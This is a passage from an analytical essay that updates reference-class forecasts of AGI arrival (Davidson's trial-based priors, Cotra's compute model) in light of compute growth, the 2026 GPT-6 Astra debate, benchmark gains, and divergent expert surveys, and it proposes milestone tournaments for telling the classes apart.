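years until AGI = log(computation required / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Computation here means effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Suppose AGI required a trillion times as much as the largest training run in 2020. With total growth of 3.6 times a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra, closing the gap would take about 22 years. Raising only the algorithmic part from 30% to 68% would cut this to 18 years, and raising it to 200% would cut it to 13. (Cotra's actual median was later, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a while.)

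Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated rates such as that of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. A distribution would have shown more of the uncertainty, but Cotra would still have had to decide which past improvements in algorithms to base it on. Later research found that these rates can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Her choice of past improvements as a reference class therefore did more than any other choice to make her forecast too late.

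## What AI progress since 2020 says about the weights

Cotra's error about the rate of algorithmic progress came to light because she had estimated something people could measure every year. Most reference classes yield an estimate only for the arrival of AGI, so there are far fewer chances to prove them wrong. But in the six years since the end of Davidson's record of failures, companies have trained much larger and more capable models. If any of this favors one class over another, the weights should change.

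### Six more years without AGI

The simplest check is to take the hyperprior that gave first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 equal weights in 1956 and extend it to the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Weight in 2020 | Chance of no AGI in 2021–2026 | Weight if 2026 ends without AGI | Weight if AGI arrives in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 7.4% | 92.4% | 7.0% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 36% | 96.4% | 36% | 60% |
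| 1/1000 | 56% | 99.4% | 57% | 15% |

Six more years without AGI hardly change the weights, because all three rules made that outcome very likely. Its probability was 92.4% under the fastest rule and at most 99.4% under the others. Evidence shifts weight between two rules only to the extent that its probability differs between them, and here the largest difference is a factor of 1.08. In total, the years without AGI now favor 1/1000 over 1/100 by a factor of about 1.6, which would not double until about 2273, even if AGI still hadn't arrived by then.

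The forecast barely changes either. At the end of 2020 the mixture gave AGI a 3.5% chance of arriving within ten years, and at the end of 2026 it would give 3.3%.

Davidson expected his own forecast to need this kind of update. He suggested that anyone who could already rule out AGI before 2025, based on what AI systems could do, should count those years as failures too. That lowered his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of the drop comes from having fewer years left, since spreading the 8.0% evenly over 16 years would leave 5.5% for the last 11.

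A success would be much more informative than a failure. If AGI arrived in 2026, that would favor 1/100 over 1/1000 by a factor of 6.3, while another year without AGI favors 1/1000 by a factor of only 1.005. After a success, the slowest rule would drop from more than half of the weight to 15% (last column of the table). The weights therefore depend a good deal on whether AGI has arrived in 2026, and some people say it has.

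### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

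Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered neither a definition nor further evidence. It also reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the current approach to AI, objected that announcing AGI without defining it confuses the debate. Marcus argued that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions, but granted that it had made important advances in some areas, such as programming.

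OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Davidson's forecasts use a stricter definition, which requires a system to do virtually any cognitive task for no more than a person would cost. Astra's scores, which Business Standard collected, fall well short of that. It completed 72.6% of a test of computer use, 59.3% of a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% of a test of automating multi-step workflows. People might fail some of these tasks too, so the scores don't measure the gap between Astra and a human worker. But a system that can do virtually any cognitive task should not fail more than half of the workflows unless most competent people would too, so 2026 so far counts as a failed trial under Davidson's definition.

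Even slight doubt about that verdict cancels the evidence from the past six years. If a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that Astra qualifies as AGI, averaging the last two columns of the table in that proportion gives almost exactly the 2020 weights. At 5%, the forecaster would end 2026 with slightly more weight on the fast rules than in 2020. The yes-or-no record is therefore uninformative if the answer is clearly no, and if there is any doubt, the resulting weights are extremely sensitive to how AGI is defined.

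A reader of Epoch AI's guide to Davidson's method anticipated this difficulty. The reader thought it reasonable to model the field as a series of trials, apart from quibbles about whether an outcome would really be AGI or only "some degree of AGI-ness". If AGI comes by degrees, there may be no year in which a trial succeeds. Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about the time of Astra. If they did, forecasters would have to change 2026 from a failure to a success after the fact, and the weights would jump even though nothing new had happened.

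### Faster growth in computation

Defining a trial as a 1% rise in the size of the largest training run gives more trials since 2020 than defining it as a calendar year. The number of calendar-year trials doesn't depend on what companies do.

Davidson started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. His cautious case, a $100 million training run by 2036, implied growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 2,200). He thought this cautious because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. His aggressive case, a $100 billion run, implied 6.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's largest published estimate by September 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 operations, 3.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so the largest run had grown almost as much in five years as Davidson's cautious case allowed for in sixteen.

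In his terms, about 750 trials took place in those five years, or 150 a year. The cautious case had about 48 a year and the aggressive case about 92.

More trials a year raise the forecast by giving more chances of success, but all 750 of those trials failed, which lowers it. Under Davidson's standard computation rule, which derives from 1/300 per calendar year, the failures lower the estimated chance per trial by about 7%. Trials arriving 60% faster than in the aggressive case more than offset that reduction, so someone who trusts this rule should now give AGI a higher chance *per year* than Davidson's inputs implied in 2020.

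The failures also count against the computation-based rule. It gave AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving before training runs reached 5 × 10^26 operations, while the calendar-year rule at 1/300 gave a 1.6% chance for 2021–2026. If the two rules had equal weights in 2020, the computation-based rule would now have 49% and the calendar-year rule 51%. The weights barely change, even though computation has produced far more trials than the calendar has, because failure was likely under both rules.

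The rule based on evolution does somewhat worse. Its late start date postponed the evidence against it, but trials have now begun to accumulate. It gave a 12.5% chance of AGI between GPT-3 and the 2025 estimate, so its weight in Davidson's comparison with the calendar-year rule would fall from 55% to about 52%.

Repeating Davidson's central calculation with these figures gives the following chances of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026. The calculation assumes that the number of researchers has kept growing by 11% a year and that the September 2025 estimate is for the largest run so far.

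| Largest training run by the end of 2036 | Growth over GPT-3 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's central assumption, $1 billion | 4.3 orders of magnitude | 3.1% |
| Davidson's aggressive assumption, $100 billion | 6.3 orders of magnitude | 4.6% |
| Growth continues at its 2020–2025 pace | 10.5 orders of magnitude | 7.2% |

The last row is more an upper limit than a forecast. If the price of computation falls as Davidson assumed, a run of that size would cost over a thousand trillion dollars, many times the world's annual output, so growth must slow well before then.

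The weights behind the table have barely changed since 2020. The total weight on computation has fallen from 28% to 26%, and the weight on AGI being impossible has risen from 13% to 14%. Nearly all the difference between 3.1% and 7.2% comes from assumptions about future company spending and chip prices, not about reference classes.

The choice of distribution determines whether a failure to reach AGI raises or lowers the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation will succeed. Alongside his standard rule, Davidson considered a model in which AGI is very unlikely to need more computation than all of evolution, about 10^41 operations. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41, at 4% for each, and leaves 20% for anything beyond. Each failure rules out part of the range, so the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed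 rises. It was about 4.5% after GPT-3 and is about 5.2% now. Under the standard rule, the same chance fell from 2.2% to 2.0%.

The two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same events because only one has an end point, an amount of computation that would almost certainly produce AGI. Someone who believes there is such an amount should treat each increase in computation that fails to produce AGI as a step closer to it, while someone who doesn't should treat it as a sign that AGI is harder than they had thought. The record since 2020 can't show which of them is right, because both expected it.

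Davidson chose the largest training run as his unit partly because it is measurable. He said total computation used in AI research would be a better unit in principle. If companies put a growing share of their computation into experiments, or into letting finished models work longer on each problem, the largest run will understate how many trials have taken place.

### What partial progress adds

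Davidson mentions a drawback shared by all his rules based on research effort. A field's rapid growth is a sign that earlier research went well, because people put more money and time into work that is succeeding, and the rules don't use that information. He makes a similar point about computation when he says that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investment has produced promising results. If a company spends a hundred times more because its last model was very impressive, his method counts the extra spending only as more trials.

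He deliberately left out such evidence because he wanted only a prior to start from, and he described when such a prior stops being useful. If people can tell what fraction of the way they have come, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip, they should extrapolate instead. If a goal has clear precursors, as a large settlement on Mars would, their presence or absence matters more than the prior.

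Tests of AI systems may be precursors in this sense, and scores on some of them have risen very quickly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). OpenAI reported 98% for Astra 14 months later, on a corrected and slightly smaller set. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5% in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In September, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

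The two scores come from different test setups. According to Business Standard, the higher one let Astra keep its reasoning between moves, while the standard setup removed it after every move so that models from different companies could compete on equal terms. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation that runs the test does not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

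To use these gains to weigh reference classes against each other, a forecaster needs to know how likely each class made them, and most of the classes don't provide that probability. A list of past technology goals, a record of mathematical conjectures and a rule that counts calendar years each give a chance that AGI will arrive, but not that a model will solve research mathematics first. Hanson's growth eras and Roodman's curve predict changes in world output, which test scores don't measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity allows for rapid progress in methods but predicts slow change in how people work, so high scores don't count against it either.

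The trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete comes closest to a real prediction. Anyone who extended it in 2024 or 2025 correctly expected much more capable systems by now. That is a point in favor of extrapolating AI's own progress, though the trend did not predict results on these particular tests. A sudden jump in test scores doesn't necessarily count against Epoch AI's model of insights, in which the field makes discoveries at a steady rate. Scores often stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply once systems reach the right level, so steady progress can produce one.

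AI benchmarks also form a reference class. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and that researchers have found questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. If systems usually reach the maximum score on tests that look very hard within two years, then doing so on another test is weak evidence that AGI is near, because AGI did not follow the earlier successes.

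How much evidence the gains provide also depends on how the abilities that make up AGI are related. In one version of Davidson's model, AGI requires several independent achievements. Each starts with Laplace's 50% chance, and the missing ones have gone 64 years without success. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. These figures don't depend on how many achievements the field has already completed. If AGI needed 1,000 and researchers had finished 997, those 997 would not change the model's estimate for the last three.

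Davidson presents this as a sign of how strong the assumption of independence is, and few people would accept that assumption in full. A model that learns mathematics and programming has probably gained something that helps it in law or accounting too. How far such gains carry over is the main disagreement between people who read recent progress as a sign that AGI is close and people who see a collection of separate skills with the hardest ones still missing. Davidson's 2021 examples of what AI could not yet do included running a company, writing a novel, conducting scientific research and being a good parent. We may learn a lot from AI's progress in scientific research about its prospects of running a company, but almost nothing about its prospects of being a good parent.

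Strong evidence that AGI is near can make a forecaster much more confident that it is coming soon without showing which reference class deserves the most weight. Suppose the gains since 2020 are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as they are otherwise. Under the three-rule mixture, the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from 3.3% to 26%, while the weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would change from 7%, 36% and 57% to 11%, 42% and 48%. The 1/1000 rule would still have the most weight, because early success is possible under that rule too and the gains are only indirect evidence of early success.

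AI progress since 2020 has tested people's forecasts more clearly than it has tested the reference classes. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to distrust the panel's caution about the next benchmark, but a weaker reason to move its dates for AGI, because experts who underestimate how fast scores will rise may still be right that scores measure only part of what matters. It would discredit a particular reference class only if the experts who relied on that class did worse than the rest, and most experts don't say what they relied on.

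### How far forecasts still diverge

If events since 2020 had settled much, people who follow AI closely should by now give similar dates. They don't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. The experts' forecast therefore amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their unconditional median is later. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

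On Metaculus in July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032, and a similar number expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

Different definitions explain part of this spread. We can express the rest as a disagreement about how much weight the recent evidence deserves. Suppose everyone started from the three-rule mixture, which after 2026 gives a 3.3% chance of AGI by 2036 and 7.3% by 2050. To reach the experts' 40% by 2050, someone would have to think that everything else they know about AI is about 8 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To reach the even chance by 2032 on Metaculus, they would need a factor of at least about 30. But the Metaculus forecasters may instead have started from a faster class and read less into the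 evidence, and we can't tell which from their dates alone.

The forecasts have all moved earlier. Between two AI Impacts surveys of researchers a year apart, the median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell by 13 years, and the median for the automation of all labor fell by 48. Forecasts on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five, even for a version of the question that includes robotics. Sarma and colleagues think that agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal, but these methods are not independent. Researchers, Metaculus forecasters and the people who build models all see the same product launches and read one another's work, so the shift may be one reaction to the same few events, counted several times.

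### Tests that could tell the classes apart

Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to measure anyone's calibration against. They recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones and systematic comparison of influential models with what later happens. To apply this to reference classes, a supporter of each class would write down probabilities for the same list of milestones before anyone knows the results.

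Suppose 20 milestones will each be met or missed within three years. One reference class implies that each has a 10% chance of being met, and another implies 30%. If the milestones are independent and six are met, the results favor the second class by a factor of about 22. If only two are met, they favor the first by a factor of about 10. Either result would be stronger evidence for one class over the other than centuries without AGI.

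The 20 milestones would not be fully independent, because a single new model might reach half of them at once. If all of them were reached or missed together, they would amount to one trial, and success would favor the second class by a factor of only 3. Organizers could reduce the problem by choosing milestones that depend on different things, such as a mathematical result, a year of running a small business without human decisions, a rise in the growth rate of world output, and the share of hospitals that have reorganized their work around AI. Such a list would also cover the classes that don't concern benchmarks. Hanson's and Roodman's classes are about output, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is about how slowly organizations change.

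Davidson's classes would need some adaptation, but his method allows it. A forecaster could treat each milestone as a goal that a serious field is trying to reach, with its own start date and first-trial probability. Davidson also describes a variant in which the forecaster predicts when clear signs of success will first appear, instead of when success will come. For AGI, those signs might appear years earlier, so people could score the forecast sooner. One such sign could be AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues propose as a trigger.

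The organizers would have to settle the wording in advance, specifying for each milestone the test setup, the permitted cost and who decides whether it has been met. Suppose someone had forecast in March 2026 that a model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. As of September, that forecast had come true under one test setup but not the other. People argued over Astra because such details were left open until the result was in. The test questions should also be new or secret, so that models can't have trained on them.

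A reference class that predicted the milestones well would deserve more weight, but how much more depends on whether the last steps to AGI resemble the earlier ones. A forecaster who thinks they don't could accept every result and keep their old date for AGI. The organizers could at least ask each participant to write down beforehand which results would change their AGI forecast and by how much.
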